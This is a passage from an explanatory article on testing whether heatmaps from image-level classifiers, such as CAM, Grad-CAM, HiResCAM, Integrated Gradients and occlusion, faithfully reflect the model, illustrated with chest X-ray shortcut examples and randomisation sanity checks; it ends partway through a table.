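# Testing whether heatmaps from image-level classifiers are faithful to the model

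## What a heatmap from an image-level classifier claims

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a score for each of a fixed set of classes. Developers train many classifiers on labels for whole images, which name what a picture shows but not where it is. For example, a chest X-ray may be labeled "pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung) without an outline of the collapse. This is called image-level supervision, a form of weak supervision. Its advantage is that labels cost far less than outlines. For ChestX-ray14, a widely used collection of 112,120 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), software extracted the labels from the written reports.

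A heatmap, or attribution map, is a grid of numbers laid over a picture. Each number represents how much that location mattered to the classifier's output, and high numbers usually appear as a warm-coloured patch. Some methods compute the grid from the network's internal feature maps, others from gradients or from the network's responses to edited pictures. Whatever the method, the grid amounts to a claim that the highlighted regions drove the classifier's output. That claim can be false, and a viewer can't always tell from the map alone.

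### Labels without locations

Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, explain why whole-image labels do not specify where the evidence is. Suppose the task is to find ducks. A full answer for one photograph is a mask with a 1 at every duck pixel and a 0 everywhere else, but training supplies only a single 1 or 0 for the whole photograph. If the photograph is divided into overlapping patches, a label of 1 means that at least one patch shows a duck. Learning from a label on a whole set of patches is called multiple instance learning. The learner can then learn how strongly each kind of patch is associated with the label.

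Even if the learner has the exact probability of "duck" given any patch, applying a cut-off to that probability may not recover the duck's mask. Duck photographs show water more often than they show a duck's feet, so water may be the better predictor. If it is, any cut-off low enough to include the feet also includes the water. Choe and colleagues prove that a cut-off can recover the mask only if every part of the object predicts the label at least as well as every part of the background.

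The classifier is working as trained when it treats water as evidence for "duck", because water does predict that label in those photographs. Training favors whatever features separate the classes, and these may be a few distinctive parts of the object or its usual surroundings. Choe and colleagues suggest adding photographs of ducks with visible feet and of water without ducks to change which features separate the classes.

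Shortcuts are cues that predict the label in the training data although the label is not about them. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) lists pen marks beside skin lesions, the patient's position in COVID-19 X-rays, and the drains that doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax. Drains are a worrying shortcut because the patients without one have not been treated yet. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues warned in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018) that a classifier that detects drains could score well in testing and then miss untreated patients in an emergency department.

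### A marker on the tumour X-rays

In an invented example, a hospital's cancer clinic prints a small letter in the corner of its X-rays, and no other department does. A developer collects tumour images from the clinic and healthy images from the other departments, then trains a classifier to detect tumours. The letter separates the two groups perfectly, and the classifier learns to rely on it alone. The classifier then gives a high tumour score to a new X-ray from the clinic, which has the letter in the corner and a tumour in the left lung.

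One heatmap of this score is bright on the letter. It is faithful because it highlights what drove the output, but implausible because no radiologist would accept a printed letter as evidence of cancer. A second heatmap is bright on the tumour, which makes it plausible but unfaithful. It would reassure almost anyone who saw it while hiding the model's reliance on the letter.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue for separating plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. They take these definitions from earlier work and write about language models, but the definitions also apply to image classifiers. For images, the preprint *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) defines a faithful map as one that marks all the regions that substantially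 influence the output, and no others. Jacovi and Goldberg regard a plausible but unfaithful explanation as possibly the worst case, and give the example of a judge who mistakes such an explanation for the real reason behind a prediction about reoffending.

An expert who says a heatmap looks right is judging its plausibility, not its faithfulness to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who could judge faithfulness by eye would already understand the model and would not need the map. They also argue that an explanation can be helpful without being faithful. They describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would soon learn to distrust predictions that came with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, although every highlight was false. Because any explanation simplifies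 the model, Jacovi and Goldberg want faithfulness measured in degrees rather than as a yes or no.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks the way several published COVID-19 detectors had been trained, with positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another. Heatmaps of these networks often highlighted the laterality markers, which label the patient's left or right side. The researchers then swapped markers between a positive and a negative image. A marker typical of the positive source raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the reverse swap lowered them. Both changes were larger than those produced by swapping random patches of the same size. Editing the images was necessary to establish that the highlighted markers influenced the output.

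### The score that a map explains

A classifier usually produces several numbers, and a heatmap explains one of them, called the target score. The preprint *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) uses networks that produce 14 raw numbers for each X-ray, one per finding. Each raw number is a logit, written *z*, and can take any value. The formula *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns it into a probability between 0 and 1.

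The choice between logit and probability matters for any test that edits the image. If covering a region lowers the logit from 6 to 4, the probability falls only from 0.998 to 0.982, and the region looks irrelevant. The same drop of 2 from a logit of 1 lowers the probability from 0.73 to 0.27. The choice of class matters too. When a classifier mistakes a goose for a duck, a map of the duck score is meant to explain the mistake, while a map of the goose score is meant to show whatever evidence there was for the right answer that was outweighed. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* includes the choice between the predicted and the true class among the design decisions that change test results.

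A clinic acts on a decision, which depends on both the model's score and a threshold, and a heatmap doesn't show the threshold. At a second hospital, one network from Chapagai and colleagues still ranked X-rays with edema (fluid in the lungs) well above those without it, but with the threshold from the training hospital, it flagged only one of the 121 positive cases. A perfectly faithful heatmap of the edema score would not have revealed this problem.

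### Two meanings of ground truth

Many papers check a heatmap against "ground truth". Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) distinguish two meanings of the phrase in the preprint *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*. The first is the set of features that determine the label in the world. The second, which is the only one relevant to faithfulness, is the set of features that influence this particular model, including any spurious ones. In the invented hospital, the tumour is the ground truth in the first sense and the letter is the ground truth in the second.

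A localisation score measures how well a heatmap overlaps a radiologist's outline or a box drawn around an object. In the simplest version, the pointing game, a map scores a hit when its brightest point falls inside the annotated region. Chapagai and colleagues used it on 520 findings. Maps from their convolutional network hit 57.5% of the time, and maps from their vision transformer, a newer type of network, hit 38.1%. Radiologists who marked a single point hit 88.8% of the time.

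These results show that the maps are a poor low-effort way to outline objects, but they show little about whether the maps are faithful. The maps may have misrepresented the networks, or the networks may have based some of their scores on something other than the lesion, as in the invented hospital, where a faithful map would score zero.

Telling these apart requires testing the classifier as well as the map. The preprint *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026) does both for mammograms. It tests the map by removing the most highlighted pixels first, then starting again with the least highlighted, and comparing how far the score drops. It tests the classifier by filling in the lesion from the surrounding tissue and recording the drop in the score, then subtracting the average drop for up to five regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. A result above zero means that the classifier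 relies on the lesion more than on random tissue, whatever the heatmap shows.

### Necessary regions and sufficient regions

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues define the importance of a region as the target score for the full image minus the score after the region's removal. Suppose the tumour X-ray scores 0.95. With the letter covered it scores 0.10, so the letter's importance is 0.85. With the tumour painted out it scores 0.94, so the tumour's importance is 0.01. (Removal always means putting something else there, which can disturb the output in its own right. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues avoid the difficulty with artificial images built so that parts come out cleanly.)

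This difference measures whether a region is necessary, meaning that the score falls without it. A region is sufficient if it keeps the score high when the rest of the image is blank. A single letter is both necessary and sufficient. If the clinic prints the letter in two corners, covering either one leaves the score near 0.95 because the other remains, so by the subtraction above neither letter has any importance. Yet covering both would lower the score to 0.10, and either letter on an otherwise blank image would produce a high score, so each is sufficient but not necessary. When a classifier needs two cues together, each cue is necessary but not sufficient, because removing either one makes the score collapse and neither can keep it high alone.

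So "this region mattered" is ambiguous whenever the evidence is redundant, and a heatmap has only one number per location to show it. Heatmap methods assume that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg point out but don't endorse. The two letters violate it, because what one contributes depends on whether the other is there.

Real images often contain redundant evidence. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital system that an X-ray came from. Its maps were especially bright on a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture, but the network did not need the token. On average, 35.7 of the 49 subregions in its final grid each indicated the correct hospital system with at least 95% probability. The subregions are not fully independent, because each draws on pixels outside its own square, but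 covering the token would clearly not have hidden the hospital system. This matters because the hospital system predicts disease. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from one system and 1.2% of those from another.

The preprint *AgroVisNet* (2026), which presents a classifier for leaf diseases, reports that sufficiency tests were more informative than deleting a small region, presumably because a leaf that fills the frame offers plenty of other evidence. A model can also use real evidence and a shortcut together. The 2025 paper *Mask of Truth* describes a chest X-ray model that used both the heart and the pacemaker to detect an enlarged heart. A heatmap that highlighted only the heart would satisfy a cardiologist but leave out the pacemaker, which the model also used.

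Some of the evidence a classifier uses has no specific location for a heatmap to show. In a chest X-ray, the beam can enter from the back or the front, and sicker patients are more often X-rayed from the front. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) found that pixels across the whole image, including the lungs, help to identify the view. A pneumonia classifier could therefore exploit the view and still produce a heatmap that looks normal. The paper detected this dependence without a heatmap, by showing that the pneumonia score itself predicted the view.

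### Who relies on these maps

Developers use heatmaps to look for shortcuts before release, as DeGrave and colleagues did with their COVID-19 networks. Those networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from a new source. If the heatmap is wrong, developers can miss a shortcut and release the product with it.

Clinicians see heatmaps beside individual predictions. The heatmaps are meant to help them notice when the evidence is in the wrong place, but support for this benefit is modest at best. The 2026 systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the model's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap, but the additional gain from the heatmap was not statistically significant.

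Results are worse when the model is wrong. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) gave 94 radiographers and students the heatmaps and diagnoses of a model that was right on only 12 of 21 examinations. The feedback generally improved their accuracy, but not where the model was wrong. In the preprint *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians and medical students and found that half trusted false diagnoses across all the types of explanation. Heatmaps were associated with the most false diagnoses, though each participant saw only one correct and one incorrect case per type.

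Chapagai and colleagues offer a reason readers may fail to catch such errors. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest, and for the convolutional network the typical value was about the same whether its finding was right or wrong. At the training hospital, this measure distinguished correct findings from false alarms no better than chance. It did somewhat better on X-rays from Vietnam, but still worse than the model's own confidence. The measure is crude, since a map can concentrate on the chest but highlight the wrong organ. The researchers also did not test human readers.

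A heatmap that looks wrong can also do harm. The preprint *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026) describes a lesion that the model correctly called malignant. Seven of eight readers thought the heatmap pointed to the wrong region, and seven of the eight kept their original verdict of benign. This is a single case, chosen as an example of failure. The heatmap may have misrepresented a sound model, or it may have accurately shown that the model reached the right answer from the wrong region, and the readers could not tell which.

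## Choosing the map and the score it explains

To make a heatmap, a developer has to choose a method, a score for it to explain and, for many methods, a layer of the network and a rule for negative numbers. Different choices can produce different maps of the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in the preprint *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method relies on assumptions and that a map means little unless its maker states them. They cite an experiment with six methods and four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings of the features.

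### Class activation mapping

A convolutional network slides small filters over an image, layer after layer. Each filter in the last convolutional layer produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers showing how strongly one visual pattern appears at each location. Here, *f*ₖ(*x*, *y*) denotes the value of feature map *k* at location (*x*, *y*).

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced class activation mapping (CAM) for networks that do very little after this last grid. Global average pooling reduces each feature map to a single number, its average. One final layer then multiplies each of these numbers by a weight *w*ₖ, which is different for each class, and adds up the results to get the logit *S*. Zhou and colleagues write the pooling as a sum instead of an average, which only changes the scale, and they set the constant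 term of the final layer to 0. The logit is then

*S* = Σₖ *w*ₖ [ Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ *f*ₖ(*x*, *y*) ].

The order of addition makes no difference, so the sum over locations can go on the outside:

*S* = Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ Σₖ *w*ₖ *f*ₖ(*x*, *y*) ].

The part in brackets is the class activation map. If one feature has the value 3 and the weight 2 at some location, and another has the value 1 and the weight −4, that location gets 6 − 4 = 2. The values at all locations add up to exactly the logit, because the network only weights and adds after the last grid. (If the final layer does have a constant term, the map adds up to the logit minus that constant.)

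Many networks don't end this way, so Zhou and colleagues had to rebuild theirs, and their maps explain the rebuilt networks rather than the originals. They replaced the last layers of VGGnet with a new convolutional layer and the pooling, then retrained it. Its error rate on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, rose from 31.2% to 33.4%. For the older AlexNet it rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, and two extra layers brought it back down to 44.9%.

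### From grid cells to pixels

The last grid is much coarser than the image. In the rebuilt VGGnet it has 14 × 14 cells, so each cell corresponds to 16 × 16 pixels of a 224 × 224 image. Zhou and colleagues enlarge the grid to the size of the image by interpolation and overlay it on the image.

The enlarged map's values no longer add up to the logit. They add up to roughly 256 times the logit, because each cell now fills 256 pixels. Dividing by 256 would correct the total but not how it is distributed among the pixels, because each cell's value depends on a region of the image much larger than the cell's own square, and the regions of neighbouring cells overlap.

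Suppose a cell's value is max(0, *a* + *b* − 1), where *a* is the brightness of a pixel inside the cell's square and *b* is the brightness of a pixel in the next square. When both are 1, the cell's value is 1, and blackening either pixel reduces it to 0. The enlarged map still assigns the whole value to the square that contains *a*. The decomposition gives each grid cell's exact contribution, but it doesn't trace that contribution back to the pixels that produced it.

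### Grad-CAM and HiResCAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, extended the idea to convolutional networks with other endings, without retraining. Their method replaces the weight *w*ₖ with a gradient, which measures how much the logit would change if a feature value increased slightly. A feature map has a gradient at every location, and Grad-CAM averages them into one number per feature map:

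αₖ = average over (*x*, *y*) of ∂*S*/∂*f*ₖ(*x*, *y*)

Grad-CAM(*x*, *y*) = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ *f*ₖ(*x*, *y*) )

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. In a network with global average pooling, the gradient is the same everywhere in a feature map, so averaging it loses nothing and the result is the same as CAM except for the scale and the missing negative values. In other networks, the gradient can vary across a feature map, and averaging removes that variation.

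Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed leaving out the average. HiResCAM multiplies each feature value by the gradient at its own location:

HiResCAM(*x*, *y*) = Σₖ ∂*S*/∂*f*ₖ(*x*, *y*) × *f*ₖ(*x*, *y*)

A network with a single 2 × 2 feature map shows the difference. Its final layer has one weight per location and no constant term, so the gradients are the weights. Their average is (3 + 0 + 0 − 1)/4 = 0.5.

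| Location | Feature value | Gradient | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Upper right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower right | 2 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Sum | | | 2 | 4 |

The logit is 3 × 2 − 1 × 2 = 4. Grad-CAM makes the two active corners equally bright, although one of them lowers the score. HiResCAM assigns 6 to the upper left and −2 to the lower right, which add up to the logit. Setting the lower-right feature to 0 would raise the logit from 4 to 6.

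Draelos and Carin prove that this works for every network in which a single fully connected layer, which gives each of its inputs a separate weight, follows the last convolutional layer. In such a network, the logit is a weighted sum of the feature values and its gradients are the weights, so the HiResCAM map consists of the terms of that sum. Neither method has this guarantee in a network with several fully connected layers. The standard ResNet, DenseNet and GoogLeNet designs use global average pooling, so CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same map at the last convolutional layer if all three treat negative values the same way.

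To compare Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on networks where their maps can differ, Draelos and Carin trained variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 with one fully connected layer and no global average pooling. They used PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of photographs with 20 object classes. For each class, they measured the average distance between the Grad-CAM map and each location's contribution to the logit. It ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes, both in the ResNet variant. HiResCAM's distance was always 0 by construction, because in these networks its formula is also the formula for the contributions.

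Crowd workers compared Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps for 250 combinations of image and class. For most classes, they more often judged the Grad-CAM highlight to be bigger, rounder and more focused on the named object. For dogs, they chose Grad-CAM as more focused in 53% of answers and HiResCAM in 26%. Grad-CAM maps also overlapped slightly better with outlines of the objects, scoring 31.8% against HiResCAM's 29.1% on the ResNet variant and 29.4% against 28.9% on the DenseNet variant. A developer who chose by eye or by localisation score would therefore have picked Grad-CAM, even though its maps were less faithful to these networks than HiResCAM's.

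But the faithful map is sometimes the more plausible one. Draelos and Carin also show two chest CT scans in which a model detected lung abnormalities. HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, whereas Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and body wall.

### A network that cannot use the bottom of the image

In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) tested these methods on a network with a known blind area. They took a version of VGG16 with a final grid of 14 × 14 cells and permanently set to 0 all the weights connecting the bottom nine rows of the grid to the rest of the network. The upper cells also draw on pixels further down, so the blind area covers only the bottom 54 of the image's 224 rows of pixels, or 24%. The network still classified 66.5% of ImageNet validation images correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same network without this change.

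The researchers then made two sets of 100 images, each showing two animals of the same class, with the lower one mostly or wholly inside the blind area. They made the first set by joining parts of two photographs and the second with the image generator DALL·E 3. Any brightness on the lower animal is an error, because nothing in the blind area can affect the output.

Their measure squares the map's values in the blind area, adds them up and takes the square root, then divides by the same quantity for the whole map. The blind area is 24% of the map, so a completely even map would score about 49 out of 100 (the square root of 0.24 is 0.49). Grad-CAM scored 22.7 on the joined photographs and 21.6 on the generated images. Five related methods scored between 18.5 and 32.7. EigenCAM, which uses only the feature maps and no class score, scored 51.7 and 55.8, no better than an even map. HiResCAM scored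 0 on both sets.

These errors occur because most of the methods multiply each feature map by a single number. If one filter responds to fur, and fur on the upper animal raises the score, the whole feature map gets a positive multiplier. The heatmap then highlights the fur on the lower animal too, although the network discards that part of the grid. HiResCAM avoids the error because the gradients there are 0.

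Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a result about Grad-CAM for a simpler network with one convolutional layer and one linear layer. The weights are random, as they are before training, except that those for the lower half of the grid are 0. If the network has more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value is positive wherever the image isn't completely black, including in the blind half. This happens because random weights make the weighted sum at any location as likely to be negative as positive, and the ReLU sets the negative sums to 0, which leaves a positive average. Because the theorem assumes random weights, it doesn't show that a trained network will have the problem, so the experiment on the trained VGG16 matters more.

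HiResCAM made the opposite error on that network. Its enlarged map was blank over the bottom 61% of the image, although only the bottom 24% could not affect the score. The 82 rows of pixels between the two boundaries could affect the score, but the map was always 0 there. This happened because enlarging the map treats each grid cell as if it depended only on the pixels beneath it.

### Gradients at the pixels

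A developer can avoid the coarse grid by taking gradients at the input pixels. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel's three colour values, ignored the signs, and kept the largest of the three gradients. The map shows which pixels would change the score most if they changed slightly. It doesn't show whether a change would raise or lower the score, or how much a pixel's current value contributes to the score.

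Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a small example of the second problem. Let *f*(*x*) = 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*), which rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is 0, so the gradient map gives *x* no importance, even though changing *x* to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Networks often behave like this when the evidence is more than sufficient.

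Their method, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline image *x*′, usually black, to the actual image *x*. For pixel value *i* it is

IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + *t*(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ d*t*,

where *F* is the output to explain and *t* runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the integral is 0.5 and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1. That equals the whole change in the output. Integrated Gradients always has this property, known as completeness: the attributions add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′). According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness is what gives the size and sign of an attribution their meaning.

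Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model whose output is the smaller of two inputs, with *x*₁ = 1, *x*₂ = 3 and a baseline of 0 for both. Integrated Gradients assigns the entire output of 1 to *x*₁, because *x*₁ is the smaller value all along the path from the baseline to the input. The Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could be changed from their baseline values to their actual values, assigns 0.5 to each. Both results satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between them somewhat subjective. But setting *x*₂ to 0 would reduce the output to 0, so *x*₂ is necessary for the output even though Integrated Gradients assigns it 0.

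The baseline has a similar effect. With a black baseline, a black pixel gets an attribution of 0, because *x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ is 0. The air around a collapsed lung looks dark on an X-ray, so a black baseline can suppress the region a doctor would want to check.

### Covering parts of the image

Occlusion does not require gradients. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes covering parts of an image to find out which ones affect the classifier's output. The developer slides a patch over the image and records

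occlusion(*x*, *y*) = *S*(image) − *S*(image with a patch over (*x*, *y*)).

This is the subtraction that Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use to define a region's importance, repeated across the image. A small patch can leave much of an object visible, while a large one blurs the map. Selvaraju and colleagues tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and chose 35 as a compromise between sharpness and smoothness.

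Selvaraju and colleagues also used occlusion maps as a reference for judging other maps. Over 2,510 images, Grad-CAM had a rank correlation of 0.254 with occlusion, compared with 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, a variant of pixel gradients. They concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful than the alternatives. But a correlation of 0.254 is weak, and occlusion is an imperfect reference because it misses redundant evidence.

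RISE (randomized input sampling for explanation) partly solves the problem of redundancy by covering many regions at once. It blackens random parts of the image, records the score, and repeats this with many random masks, often thousands. With masks that either show or hide each pixel, the value at a pixel is the average score of the copies in which that pixel stayed visible:

RISE(*x*, *y*) = average of *S*(image × mask) over masks that show (*x*, *y*).

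In the invented hospital from the previous section, the classifier gives 0.95 when it detects a printed letter and 0.10 when it doesn't. Suppose each RISE mask shows each region with probability one half, independently of the others. If the X-ray has one letter, RISE gives that letter 0.95 and every other region (0.95 + 0.10)/2, or about 0.53. If it has two letters, occlusion gives both 0, but RISE gives both 0.95. RISE gives the other regions about 0.74, because at least one letter is visible in three quarters of the masks.

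The example also shows that a RISE value has no natural zero. An irrelevant region gets 0.53 or 0.74, so a region's value is informative only when compared with the values of other regions. RISE also assumes that the classifier behaves sensibly on images with half their content blacked out, which real classifiers may not do. It is slow, and some developers train a second network to draw the maps instead.

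### Maps without a class

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers. In every layer, it updates each list by mixing in information from the others, in proportions set by attention weights. An extra list, the class token, collects information for the final prediction.

Attention rollout combines these weights into a map. For each layer, it averages the several sets of attention weights into one table *A*. It then averages *A* with the identity matrix *I*, which represents the part of each list that the layer carries forward unchanged, and multiplies the results for all *L* layers:

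rollout = ½(*A*_L + *I*) × … × ½(*A*₂ + *I*) × ½(*A*₁ + *I*).

The row for the class token gives one number per patch. The formula contains neither a class nor a logit, so a chest X-ray model that scores 14 findings gets the same rollout map for all of them. The map also doesn't show whether the information from a patch raised or lowered a score. Rollout describes how the network could have mixed information between patches, not which patches drove a particular score. EigenCAM has the same limitation, as do the attention weights that some pathology models assign to slide patches when a developer displays those weights directly as a heatmap.

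### Which class, and logit or probability

The class-specific methods can produce a separate map of the same image for each of the classifier's classes. Zhou and colleagues show a photograph of a domed building where the "dome" map highlights the round upper part and the "palace" map highlights the flat lower part. Neither map is wrong, because they explain different scores.

A map can look convincing even for a class to which the network assigns almost no probability. Selvaraju and colleagues made imperceptible changes to a photograph of a dog and a cat, so that the network gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer" (a breed of dog) about 10⁻²⁰. The Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog. They present this as evidence that Grad-CAM is robust to such attacks, but the map also didn't show how low the probability of "boxer" was. Software usually rescales each map so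 that its brightest point is 1, which makes weak evidence look as bright as strong evidence.

The choice between logit and probability depends on how the network computes its probabilities. When the classes compete, a softmax function makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the gradient of the probability of class *c* at a pixel *x* is

∂*p*_c/∂*x* = *p*_c ( ∂*z*_c/∂*x* − Σⱼ *p*ⱼ ∂*z*ⱼ/∂*x* ),

where each *z* is a logit and the sum covers all the classes. A probability map therefore includes evidence about the other classes. Suppose a classifier knows only ducks and geese, and water raises both logits equally. Water is bright in a map of the duck logit but absent from a gradient map of the duck probability, because it doesn't help to separate ducks from geese. The first map answers "what raised the duck score?" and the second answers "why a duck rather than a goose?"

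Simonyan and colleagues preferred logits, the scores before the softmax, for the related task of generating an image that represents a class. The probability of a class can rise just because the scores of other classes fall, and they wanted the image generation to concentrate on the class itself. Selvaraju and colleagues also use logits, as do Sarpong and Commey. Sundararajan and colleagues instead define Integrated Gradients for an output between 0 and 1.

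The networks that Chapagai and colleagues tested compute the probability of each finding from its own logit alone. The gradient of the probability *p* is therefore *p*(1 − *p*) times the gradient of the logit. That factor is the same for the whole image, so after rescaling, the probability and the logit give identical maps for pixel gradients, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM.

The same isn't true of occlusion. If covering one region lowers a logit of 6 by 2 and covering another lowers it by 6, the second region looks three times as important as the first in logits, but about 32 times as important in probabilities, because the drop of 2 barely changes the probability. Integrated Gradients changes too, because *p*(1 − *p*) varies along the path. Its total is also harder to interpret in logits. If the black baseline image has a probability of 0.01, its logit is about −4.6, so the attributions for an image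 with a logit of 6 add up to about 10.6.

### Which layer, and what to do with negative values

Grad-CAM can be computed at any convolutional layer. Selvaraju and colleagues compared layers in VGG16 and AlexNet and found that the maps located the object less well at earlier layers, whose filters respond to small local patterns. They recommend the last convolutional layer as the best compromise between semantic information and spatial detail. However, they compared the maps by eye and judged whether the highlight fell on the object, not whether it matched the network's computation. There is a mathematical reason to use the last layer with HiResCAM, because the guarantee that Draelos and Carin prove holds only there. Applied to the input image, HiResCAM is the same as gradient times input, which produces much noisier maps.

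A finer grid also changes the map, but may require a different network. GoogLeNet's last grid has 7 × 7 cells. When Zhou and colleagues rebuilt the network with a 14 × 14 grid, its localisation error fell from 49.3% to 43.0%, but its classification error rose from 11.3% to 13.2%. Both measures allow the network five guesses per image, and localisation requires one guess to have both the right class and the right location.

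Grad-CAM normally uses a ReLU to discard negative values. Selvaraju and colleagues argue that negative locations probably belong to other classes, and report that localisation error rose from 59.65% to 74.98% in a test without the ReLU. This result supports using ReLU to find objects, but it is weak evidence that the map is faithful. In the 2 × 2 example, ReLU turns the HiResCAM values of 6 and −2 into 6 and 0, so the map no longer adds up to the logit and the evidence against the class is lost. Taking absolute values, as Simonyan and colleagues do for pixel gradients, would give 6 and 2, making the evidence against the class look like evidence for it. Selvaraju and colleagues map the opposing evidence separately by reversing the sign of the gradients before averaging, but in the 2 × 2 example that map would be blank because averaging hides the negative gradient. A signed HiResCAM map, with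 one colour for positive values and another for negative ones, would show both corners correctly.

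## First checks with control maps and randomised models

Two quick checks can expose a bad heatmap before more detailed testing. The first randomises the network to remove what it has learned, then measures whether the heatmap changes. The second compares the heatmap with control maps made without the network, such as random noise, a blob in the centre of the image or an outline of the image's edges.

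People can easily mistake an edge drawing for a heatmap. An edge detector is a standard tool that marks sharp transitions between light and dark, and it needs neither a classifier nor training data. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared edge drawings with a classifier's heatmaps and found that several heatmap methods produced strikingly similar pictures. The edges in a photograph of a bird outline the bird, so a viewer who expects the classifier to use the bird may mistake them for an explanation.

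### Randomising the weights or the labels

A network's weights hold what it learned in training. If a heatmap depends on what the network learned, replacing the weights with random numbers should change the map. The check has four steps:

1. Make a map of one image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the final layer with random numbers and make the map again for the same class.
3. Randomise the layer before it as well, make another map, and continue until the whole network is random.
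4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

A variant randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others unchanged, which shows which layers the map depends on. Neither version requires training.

The label check does require training. The developer shuffles the labels of the training images, trains a second network of the same design on them, and compares the two networks' maps of the same test images. Large networks can memorise shuffled labels. The networks that Adebayo and colleagues trained this way gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of their training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. A map that looks the same for both networks can't explain how images relate to their labels, because the second network never learned that relation.

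Adebayo and colleagues ran the weight check on Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, and on small networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (clothing). They ran the label check on the small networks. They compared maps by rank correlation, both with and without the signs of the values. For the ImageNet maps they added the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches, and a measure based on the directions of edges.

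Pixel gradients and Grad-CAM passed the checks. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU on the way back to the pixels, failed. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. Both methods' maps hardly changed even when the whole network was random. For an X-ray from a contest to estimate children's bone age, guided backpropagation gave virtually indistinguishable maps for a trained network and a random one. When a network was trained on images of digits with shuffled labels, the guided backpropagation map still highlighted most of the digit.

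Whether a method passes the randomisation test depends partly on the similarity measure. Adebayo and colleagues count Grad-CAM as a pass, but by SSIM its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

### Why a picture survives random weights

Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible in their maps after several stages of randomisation, and the rank correlation with the original maps stayed high when it was computed on absolute values. When the signs were kept, the correlation fell to about 0 almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

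Both methods multiply a gradient by the pixel's own value (or, for Integrated Gradients, by its distance from the baseline), so the picture itself enters the map. An invented image of four pixels, two in the black background and two in a white digit, shows the effect:

| Pixel | Brightness | Gradient, trained | Gradient, random | Product, trained | Product, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
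| Background | 0 | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Digit | 1 | 0.8 | −0.7 | 0.8 | −0.7 |
| Digit | 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

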